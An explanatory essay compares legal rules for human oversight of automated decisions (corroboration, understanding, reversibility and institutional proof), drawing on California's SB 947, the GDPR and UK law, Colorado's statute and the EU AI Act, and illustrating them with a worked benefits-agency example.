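California adopted a different kind of rule when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The reviewer may use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it to make the decision.

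All the examples on that list are evidence about the employee. Suppose a system gives a warehouse worker a low productivity score and recommends dismissal. The manager doesn't know the system's limits or the factors behind the score, and couldn't predict what would change it. But the manager can still corroborate the conclusion by checking completed orders and finding that the worker filled half as many as colleagues on the same shift. The rule suits the harm that its author had in mind. A press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (California State Senate, 2026), refers to people who lost their jobs because a system made a mistake, and evidence about their work could have exposed such mistakes.

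Corroboration requires less evidence than independent justification. A colleague's remark that the worker "can be slow" supports a low score a little, but it would hardly justify dismissal on its own. SB 947 doesn't specify how strong the supporting evidence must be.

It also lets the reviewer check an output against the data that produced it. This can catch a calculation error but not a fault in the data, because the reviewer relies on the same false record as the system. An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the California Legislature's analysis, but the enacted text omits this requirement.

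Officers at the benefits agency would catch far more mistakes by checking evidence that is independent of the system's. Suppose they compare each recommendation with the claimant's payslips, which support 98% of the correct recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones. They would then confirm 931 of the 950 correct recommendations and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. About 0.5% of the 936 payments that stopped would stop wrongly, compared with 5% if the agency followed every recommendation. The agency would also keep paying 19 people who weren't entitled, at least until it found better evidence. Now suppose that officers check only the tax records that the system used, and that misleading entries in those records caused all 50 mistakes. Every recommendation would match its record, so the agency would wrongly stop all 50 payments.

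An employer can also argue that it had no duty to corroborate because it did not primarily rely on the system. The statute does not define "primarily relies", and employers and employees will probably litigate its meaning, according to the National Law Review (2026). But once someone has shown that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on it.

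### Systems that no reviewer can follow

Critics worry that requiring a person to understand each decision would rule out useful systems. Suppose the benefits agency can buy a new system that makes 10 wrong recommendations a week instead of 50, but nobody, including its developer, can follow its reasoning. If the rule requires a person to state the main factors in each case, or to predict what would change the output, the agency has to keep the old system.

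If the officers catch 60% of the old system's 50 weekly errors, 20 claimants still wrongly lose their money each week. With the new system and no human review, only 10 would. The officers would have to catch 80% of the old system's errors to match that. If they catch fewer, the rule causes the agency to wrongly stop more payments than it would with the new system. Defenders of the rule can say that its purpose is human control, not accuracy, but the extra claimants would still lose their income.

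The objection has much less force against a rule that demands independent justification. However obscure the new system is, an officer can still check the payslips in the file, and might even catch some of the 10 remaining errors. But this works only if a person can settle the question without the system. An officer can tell from the payslips whether Marta earned more than €600 in March, but a doctor may be unable to tell whether a faint pattern in a scan means that a tumour will spread, if the software responds to features that no radiologist can see. The doctor could then justify following the recommendation only by pointing to how often the software has been right, and a strict understanding requirement would deny patients a tool that may save lives.

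### What machine-checked proofs show

Mathematicians have a way to establish that a result is correct when nobody can follow all of its reasoning. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a program could check it.

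One program of this kind is a proof assistant. Mathematicians first write the theorem in a formal language. The proof must then reach the theorem in steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by one of a small set of logical rules. A short core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or a machine found the proof, and even if nobody ever reads its millions of steps. People need to trust only the translation of the theorem into the formal language and the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine.

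Machine-checked proof is a counterexample to the idea that nobody can know a conclusion is right without following the reasoning behind it. Nobody has to understand the whole proof, but someone has to understand the statement of the theorem, because the proof checker's kernel will certify a valid proof even if someone wrote the theorem down wrongly.

Decisions about people seldom allow a check like this. A program could verify the arithmetic that compares Marta's wages with the limit, but no kernel can verify that she earned €1,200 in March, because that is a fact about the world and the records may be wrong. A proof assistant also checks each proof, whereas a system's accuracy record describes only its average performance. An officer who knows that the new system is right 99 times in 100 still doesn't know whether it is right about this claimant. The analogy therefore supports using an opaque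 system when someone can check each result by a reliable method, but it doesn't support trusting the system because it is usually right.

Even a perfect check that a decision is correct does not explain why it is correct. Mathematicians often keep looking for a proof they can follow after a theorem has been checked, because they want to know why it is true. A claimant whose payment stops has a stronger interest in the reason, since knowing it lets her see what to dispute and what she would have to change to qualify again.

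### Limiting the stakes or accepting corroboration

Defenders of the understanding requirement can concede part of the objection by allowing opaque systems where little depends on them. The benefits agency might let the new system choose which files officers read first, but still require an officer who can justify the decision to approve every stop in payments. This keeps some of the gain in accuracy and ensures that no one loses income because of an unexplained output. But the order matters too if officers never reach the last files, and a sum as small as €50 may be a week's food for some claimants. Limiting opaque systems to low-stakes decisions is also least attractive in medicine, where high stakes are often the best reason to want the more accurate system.

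The other reply is to accept evidence in place of comprehension. SB 947 does this for each case, and the FDA's device route does it for a whole product. Under that route, software that clinicians can't review independently may still reach patients if the maker shows it is safe and effective. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that takes this idea further for devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to assess them somewhat the way clinicians are assessed. The maker would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The evidence might come from old patient records, a trial run in which the device's outputs don't affect care, or a randomised trial.

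The comparison with clinicians is fair up to a point, since patients trust surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow. But a patient can ask a surgeon about the case, and the surgeon can notice that it is unusual. The paper is only a request for comments and creates no new requirements.

Evidence about individual products is often thin. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before generative devices reach the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). If regulators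 rely on such evidence instead of requiring that a person understands the decision, they need to make sure that the evidence exists.

For the benefits agency, corroboration from an independent source seems the better requirement. It lets the agency use the more accurate system, gives Marta's payslip proper weight and gives her a reason she can dispute. It works because her case depends on a fact that someone has already recorded. If the agency instead used a system to stop payments to people who were likely to take undeclared work in the next six months, no payslip could yet confirm or refute the recommendation. Under a rule like SB 947's, the agency could not use that output, which seems right when the result is to take away someone's income. But a hospital that must choose which patient to scan first may have to act on a prediction that nobody can corroborate in time.

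## The case for requiring that a person can reverse the decision

An organisation that has to act on a prediction before anyone can corroborate it may still be able to undo what it did. Under Rule C, an officer must be able to reverse a decision to stop a payment before that decision does lasting harm, but nobody has to approve the decision beforehand or understand how the system reached it.

Supporters of Rule C hold that a person controls a decision if they can change what happens. For example, a bank customer who pays her electricity bill by direct debit doesn't approve each payment and doesn't know how the bank's computers work. But most people would say she controls the arrangement if she can cancel it whenever she likes and the bank refunds any wrong payment she reports. They would be less sure that a customer has control if she has to click "approve" every month and can't refuse.

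Rule C could also make better use of the officers' time. The four officers at the benefits agency could let the system stop payments and review only the cases that claimants dispute. If all 50 claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped object, along with 100 of the other 950, the officers would have 56 minutes per case instead of 8.4.

The claimants also supply the grounds for a reversal. Marta, for example, could show the officer the payslip that explains her late wages, and the officer would have to understand the payslip but not the system.

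### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the people involved in an automated decision by what would happen without them. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without it. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch.

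Suppose all four officers are ill for a week. If payments stop only when an officer signs, none stop that week, but if payments stop on Friday unless an officer objects, all 1,000 stop. Rule A therefore requires an officer to act before a payment can stop, even if the officer signs without reading, while Rule C requires only that an officer be able to object. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between these two arrangements, although an older scale of automation levels places them next to each other, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

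They think someone who is ready to intervene may protect people better than someone who approves everything. But they count a person as an overseer only if he or she is "systematically prepared" to monitor the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An officer who has a password for restoring payments but never looks at any would not qualify.

Corrective involvement also varies in timing. Synchronous control allows a person to change a decision before it takes effect, even if that takes a while. An agency would have synchronous control if it held every stop for two weeks while officers looked through the list. Asynchronous control comes later and changes how the system treats future cases. Anticipatory control consists of limits that a person sets in advance and revises after seeing how the system behaves.

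An officer who restores Marta's payment 12 days after it stopped doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the officer is changing a decision that has already taken effect. Rule C allows this reversal because its deadline is the moment when the harm becomes permanent, which may be weeks after the decision takes effect.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is a well-known philosophical account of control that began from the debate about autonomous weapons. It proposes two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing, which require more than a switch.

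Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies failed this requirement. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The agency's system has a similar fault, since it responds to when an employer pays rather than when the claimant earned the money.

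Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know the system's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system.

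Rule C meets part of the first condition. As Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, "system" here includes the people and institutions around the software. The software does not take into account when Marta earned her wages, but the agency as a whole responds to that fact if her payslip leads an officer to restore the payment. This works only for cases that reach an officer, because in all others the agency responds only to what the software responds to.

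Rule C secures less of the second. According to Kozlovski, the responsible person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act, and Rule C guarantees only the way to act. Kozlovski also lists ways of contesting decisions among the features that can support tracing. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a test driver was monitoring it from on board. Most of the blame fell on the driver, though a 2021 article in Slate notes that investigators traced the car's failure to stop to Uber's engineers, who had made it less responsive to unidentified objects. A driver may be able to brake without knowing about such a setting.

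According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, meaningful human control depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on how closely the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. On this account, the claim that control lies in the power to change what happens is too simple. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Rule C's supporters that a person can be in control without acting close to the effect in time or space, so nobody has to approve every case.

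They also discuss pilots, who by default defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency but can override it. Pilots ought to check before a flight that the cockpit will allow them to do whatever they may have to do, and designers ought to make that check possible. Likewise, before the first payment stops, an officer at the agency could learn which mistakes the system tends to make and test the function that restores a payment.

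### The timing condition

A reversal prevents lasting harm only if it comes soon enough. Counting from the day the payment stops, this means:

time to notice + time to decide + time to restore < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose a claimant notices on day 15 that the next payment hasn't arrived and immediately asks for a review. The review takes 30 days and the agency needs another 3 days to restore the payment, so the money arrives on day 48. If lasting harm begins on day 30, when the claimant loses their flat, the condition fails by 18 days, even though the officer had full authority to reverse the decision and used it correctly.

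The agency could shorten the terms on the left. A letter that reaches the claimant on day 1 would leave up to 25 days for the decision. The agency could also tell claimants before it stops the money and keep paying anyone who objects until the review ends. A 45-day review would then be quick enough, because the claimant would not yet have lost any income.

If the benefit is €900 a month, continuing to pay it for 45 days costs €1,350 per claimant. With 100 unsuccessful objections to each week's recommendations, the agency would pay €135,000 to people who weren't entitled to it, and might recover only some of that. Claimants would also learn that objecting keeps the money coming. If all 950 objected, the cost would be about €1.28 million, and the officers would have a full caseload again.

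### Reversing a decision and reversing the delegation

The bank customer could get a wrong payment refunded, and she could also cancel the direct debit. Rule C gives the officers only the equivalent of the refund. They can reverse a decision and restore one claimant's payment, but the rule does not give them the power to reverse the delegation, which would mean taking the work of deciding away from the system, perhaps because an update has made it unreliable.

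Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to decide a case without the system. Deciding 1,000 cases a week would then take 667 hours, the work of about 19 officers. The agency's four officers could decide 210. The agency could switch the system off, but it would have to leave the other 790 cases undecided and keep paying those claimants, most of whom aren't entitled to the money. A manager will probably leave the system on to avoid that expense.

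Undoing single errors takes much less time. Reopening 50 cases at 40 minutes each takes 33 hours, about a quarter of the 140 hours the officers have each week. But if a faulty update raised the number of wrong stops to 300, reopening them would take 200 hours. The agency would then be unable to reverse all the wrong stops that week, which is also when it would most need to stop using the system.

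A legislator who wants the larger power has to require it separately. For example, a rule could require the agency to be able to stop using the system within four weeks without leaving cases undecided. Keeping 15 more officers on the payroll for this would use up most of what automation saved, and officers who never decide a case from scratch may lose the skill. An agreement to borrow trained staff from other agencies would be cheaper, but it would not work if the agencies all use the same system and need their officers back at the same time.

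### Legal rights to contest

Several laws already let people seek the reversal of a decision. For example, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people demand human intervention and contest decisions that an organisation automates under the exceptions for contracts and consent.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) write in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that Article 22(3) of the GDPR makes a human available only on request, whereas Article 22(1) makes a human an essential part of the decision. They also report that Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it lacked the safeguards required by Article 22(3).

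Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain its own "suitable measures". A benefits agency would usually act under such a law, so what its claimants could demand would depend on those measures.

The United Kingdom has gone further towards replacing human involvement in the decision with a right to challenge it afterwards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But Article 22C requires them to tell people about the decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also apply when a statute authorises the decision, so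 they would cover a British benefits agency that fully automated its decisions.

Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, the reviewer must be able to change the decision (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The reviewer should also see the data behind the decision, consider any new evidence and understand the system's limitations. Expecting reviewers to understand those limitations helps because someone can have the power to reverse a decision without understanding the system.

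The deadline is less reassuring, because the organisation must act without undue delay and within one month but can take two more months if the request is complex. A claimant who asks on day 15 might get an answer around day 45, or around day 105 with the extension, and Article 22C doesn't require the agency to keep paying in the meantime. An agency could meet the extended deadline and still fail the timing condition badly. The government could correct this without a new Act, because the Secretary of State may make regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards.

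Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, comes closer to Rule C because it includes a duty to reverse. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes their post or account. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint shows that the removal wasn't warranted. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so the platform can't leave it to software alone. But the article sets no number of days, so a platform could restore a post about an election after the vote, when it is of little use.

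Washington State's law on facial recognition requires human reviewers to have the power to change decisions. The Washington State Legislature's *Meaningful human review* (2020) requires state and local agencies to provide meaningful human review when they use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on housing, jobs or criminal justice. It defines this as review or oversight by trained people "who have the authority to alter the decision under review".

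Washington's definition covers reviewers' training but doesn't say when the review must happen or how long it should take. Maria De-Arteaga, a University of Texas at Austin researcher who studies human reviewers, says in Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* that how well people catch a machine's mistakes depends heavily on their training and on the time they have. Formal authority to reverse a decision also does little if managers discourage staff from using it, as managers did at the Polish employment service.

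### Harm that comes too fast

Some harm becomes permanent almost immediately, which leaves no time for the three steps on the left side of the timing condition. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. An arrest after a false facial recognition match happens more slowly, but releasing the person doesn't undo the arrest.

One reply is to delay when the decision takes effect. Many automated decisions take effect quickly only because the organisation arranged it that way, and the agency could wait four weeks before it stops a payment. Delay doesn't help with braking, where waiting would cause the crash.

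The other reply is anticipatory control. A person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity or the distance at which they engage, and revise the settings after seeing how the car behaves. The agency could similarly forbid the system to stop payments to anyone with rent arrears unless an officer approves. Both measures are sensible, but neither reverses a decision. Adjusting the brakes limits what the system may do, and requiring an officer's approval brings back the gate. A defender of Rule C who relies on these measures concedes that the rule isn't enough for decisions of this kind.

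### Errors nobody notices

An officer cannot reverse a mistake that nobody notices. Suppose only 15 of the 50 wrongly stopped claimants object, along with 100 others. Even if the officers decide all 115 cases correctly, the other 35 claimants still lose money they were owed.

Better information is part of the answer. The ICO says that people should receive an explanation of the decision made about them, including which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced it. Such an explanation would help Marta, but it would do less for a claimant whose payment stopped because the software misapplied a savings rule the claimant has never heard of.

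The agency can also look for errors itself. At 40 minutes each, the 115 disputed cases take 77 hours, which leaves time to reopen 95 of the 885 cases that nobody disputed. A random sample of that size would contain about four of the 35 remaining errors. This is inefficient as a way to correct individual cases, but if all four errors involve late wages, the agency can search its records for every other claimant with late wages and restore those payments together. An agency can use spot checks alongside human intervention, but the ICO doesn't accept them as a substitute, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

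All this assumes that the officers can recognise a mistake. The Slate article argues that people with real discretion over a system's output are often unwilling or unable to use that discretion well. It mentions police in London who greatly overestimated the credibility of a live facial recognition system and often deferred to its incorrect matches. An officer on a disputed case has an advantage over those police, because the claimant has given a reason to doubt the system.

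### Who has to ask

A right to contest puts work on the person whom the decision has harmed. A claimant who has just lost an income, for example, must read the decision letter, find evidence and meet a deadline. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people rarely enforced Article 22's predecessor, a right in a 1995 directive, and that organisations easily circumvented it.

Platform appeals suggest that many people give up before reaching an independent body. *DSA appeals do they work*, a post on a personal blog, counts 14,989 disputes before such bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that the largest platforms decided internally. This is one blogger's tally, and many of the internal complaints had succeeded, leaving those users nothing to dispute. But the gap is very large, and by the same tally, users who go to an independent body usually win.

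An organisation can make objecting easier, for instance by including a reply form with the letter that stops the payment. Lazcoz and de Hert would go further and treat human intervention less as an individual's right than as part of the organisation's duty to comply with the law and show that it does.

One section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* shows how a legislator might write a duty to reconsider automated decisions. It covers law enforcement decisions where the usual safeguards would, for example, prejudice an investigation. The authority must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but it doesn't have to inform the person or wait for a request. In that section the duty replaces the person's rights, but another law could impose it in addition to them.

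For the benefits agency, though, reconsidering all 1,000 stops at 40 minutes each would again take about 19 officers, and its four officers would again have only 8.4 minutes per case. The agency could instead use the 95 spare reviews for claimants who are least likely to object, such as people who are seriously ill or have no fixed address. It would then have no time for the random sample, and errors among the other claimants who did not object would probably go undiscovered.

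## The case for combining tests and making the organisation prove control

Rules A, B and C fail in different ways, so a legislator could combine them to catch errors that any one of them would miss. An officer would sign every stop, be able to explain it from the file, and reopen it if the claimant objected. Suppose the officers catch 60% of the week's 50 wrong recommendations before the money stops. That leaves 20 claimants wrongly without their benefit, and if 30% of them object and win, 14 remain. Review before the stop alone would have left 20, and objections alone would have left 35.

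The officers need time for both jobs, though. If 100 other claimants object, the disputed cases take about 71 hours at 40 minutes each. That is half the officers' week, so the time for each first review falls from 8.4 minutes to 4.2. If the catch rate then drops below about 43%, more claimants wrongly lose their money than if the officers had done only the first review.

The officers can't fix this, because the agency decides how many of them it employs, which system they use and how much time they have. Some researchers therefore think the law is wrong to expect each reviewer to supply the control. They would make the organisation prove that its arrangements give people control.

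### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee algorithms in government. He found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. All of them are laws or bills, and twelve let people ask for human intervention afterwards.
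- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high.
- Seven call for "meaningful" involvement. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest a reviewer who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

These numbers are less representative of the world's laws than of the 41 texts Green collected. Ten of those texts concern risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, which he included because they were controversial.

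Green argues that the policies have two flaws. First, most of the experiments and field studies he reviews suggest that people can't reliably do what the policies require of them. Second, because policymakers assume people can, a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that it shouldn't use at all.

Green's best example of the second flaw is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores, which predict whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, when sentencing. It required judges to use their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use them if they aren't allowed to change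 any.

Human oversight also affects who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, and thinks no form of oversight could have made that system acceptable. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a similar shift in legal liability, from the people in the loop to people outside it.

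### Proof before use

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency does this in a report that answers two questions.

The organisation must first show that an algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses should be ruled out however accurate the algorithm is, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if it is open to scrutiny and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task.

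| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or mostly | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

At the benefits agency, applying a €600 earnings limit needs little discretion. It is harder to say whether the system is trustworthy enough, because it is right 95% of the time but someone whose benefits are wrongly stopped can lose their home. Deciding whether illness excuses a missed appointment would fall in the right-hand column.

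If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it on members of the public first, because these experiments are quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. Monitoring continues after the agency adopts the system.

The agency then publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

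Nobody knows which steps work until someone tests them. Defenders of procedure left that problem open, and this approach addresses it. Green assumes that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. But he doesn't ask for the same proof from officers who decide without an algorithm, and they may do worse. Suppose they would wrongly stop 80 payments a week unaided, and 20 with the system's help. The evaluation would reveal the difference, but until it was finished, 60 more claimants a week would lose money they were owed, and a small agency might never finish it. A council's approval also does little for Marta when the system misreads her late wages, so she would still need a way to contest the decision.

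### Regulating people and machine together

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the habit of adding a person wherever an algorithm seems weak. The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, a person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone, so a legislator cannot simply combine the strengths of both, as the lists suggest. The law rarely takes account of these problems.

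They also think that legislators seldom specify the person's role. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles need different working conditions. An officer who is there to correct errors needs evidence and time. One who is there to slow the process down can hardly do so if the manager sets a target of 50 cases a day.

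Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole system, and they draw lessons about technical design, human behaviour and organisations from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For the benefits agency, such a rule might cover whether the screen shows the payslip before the recommendation, how long a shift lasts and what the manager rewards. Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree among themselves. Price has argued that doctors often won't improve on medical AI, while Crootof has written about the horrific mistakes that autonomous weapons will make.

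Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) starts from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions because any official can fail. Laux proposes six principles that apply the same distrust to the people who oversee AI. For example, overseers should justify what they do, decide collectively where possible and hold their mandates only for a limited time. The agency could rotate its officers, send disputed cases to a panel and publish how often the panel disagrees with the first officer. These measures require staff, and officers may check cases less carefully if they know a panel will review them.

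### Colorado's law, clause by clause

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) combines many of these ideas in one statute. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that influence decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. However, Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Colorado Department of Law's view that the statute doesn't apply to state and local governments. On that reading, it would cover a private insurer but not the invented benefits agency.

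The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This avoids the problem with "solely" in the GDPR, because a company can't escape the law just by adding a signature. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a draft of October 2026 also presumes influence when the decision-maker sees a score or recommendation and the decision matches it, unless the company proves otherwise.

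Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute defines such review, and the department proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026. The table sorts the main clauses, using the law firm Duane Morris's (2026) summary of the proposed rules.

| Clause | Origin | Kind of requirement |
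|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Statute | Reversibility |
| The reviewer has training for the review | Statute, with detail in the proposal | Institutional duty |
| The reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence | Statute | Step |
| The reviewer does not default to the system's output | Statute | Understanding (closest fit) |
| The reviewer has access to enough information to understand the output | Statute | Understanding |
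| The reviewer did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did, whenever feasible | Proposal | Institutional duty |
| The reviewer uses no automated decision-making technology in the review | Proposal | Step |
| The company suspends the adverse outcome during the review, where possible | Proposal | Reversibility |
| The company keeps records of the review | Statute, with detail in the proposal | Institutional duty |
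| The company bears the burden of proving that a review is not commercially reasonable | Proposal | Institutional duty |

Several of these clauses depend on each other. For example, the duty to consider primary evidence should give a reviewer grounds for using the authority to override. The proposal also protects reviewers from retaliation and from managers who try to steer their decisions. The Polish employment staff who feared punishment for overriding their algorithm had no such protection.

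The information clause requires only that the reviewer have access to the information, not that they understand it, so a manual on a shared drive might be enough. However, the statute also requires developers to supply instructions for human review. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August proposal, these instructions should include, where appropriate, a way to determine the main factors behind a particular output, which no reviewer could work out alone.

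The clause "does not default to the system output" is the hardest to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees out of habit confirms the same decision as one who agrees after reading everything. The proposed records would help an inspector tell them apart, because they include timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification. The company must also give the person reasons that relate to the evidence in the case, not just a general description of how the tool works.

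The ban on automated help is meant to stop a reviewer from checking one system's output with another that may share its faults. The ban may have a gap, because the statute's definition of the technology excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A reviewer could arguably still work from an AI summary of the file, which might leave out the payslip.

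The suspension clause matters because lasting harm can begin before a review is complete. A company has 30 days to tell the person about an adverse decision and, under the proposal, 45 days from the request to complete the review, so someone who objects at once could wait until day 75. If lasting harm begins on day 30, the review comes too late unless the company suspends the decision. But the clause requires suspension only "where possible". An insurer can keep a policy running for another month, but an employer can't easily keep a vacancy open for every rejected applicant.

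The proposal puts the burden of proof on a company that refuses a review. The company must show with specific evidence that the review would be unreasonable, given factors such as the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost, the company's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. If the decision denies someone a basic human need severely and irreversibly, the proposal presumes that a review is reasonable. The company can then refuse only by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome. Including the availability of reviewers among the factors gives companies an incentive to train few of them, because they can then cite the shortage when they refuse a review.

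Even so, Colorado leaves out much of what Green wants. Nobody has to approve the system before a company uses it, and people get a review only if they ask for one. The statute's definition of review also doesn't include testing whether reviewers catch errors.

The department revised the proposal on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Witnesses disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Judging reviews by whether they change outcomes would penalise a company whose system is usually right.

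Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the department adopted final rules in late November. The rules spell out when a company may decline a request for review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The October draft had already changed some of the review duties, so companies can't rely on the August wording.

The adopted rules still need a formal opinion from the state's attorney general and become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement may take longer because the AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. It has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

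### Duties on the designer and criteria for the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Understanding and reversibility are therefore requirements for the system's design. Article 26 then requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

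For remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, Article 14 also bars the organisation from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an "anti-example" of how to regulate people and machines together.

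The UK's regulator concentrates on the reviewer. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft updated on 31 March 2026, gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change the decision;
- know, from suitable training, how the system reaches its results, what they mean and where they can go wrong; and
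- weigh the information on which the decision rests.

The person should apply the criteria to every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks don't count. If an organisation meets these requirements, its decisions are not solely automated, and the safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply. In Colorado, by contrast, a company can't avoid the review duty merely by having a person take part in the original decision.

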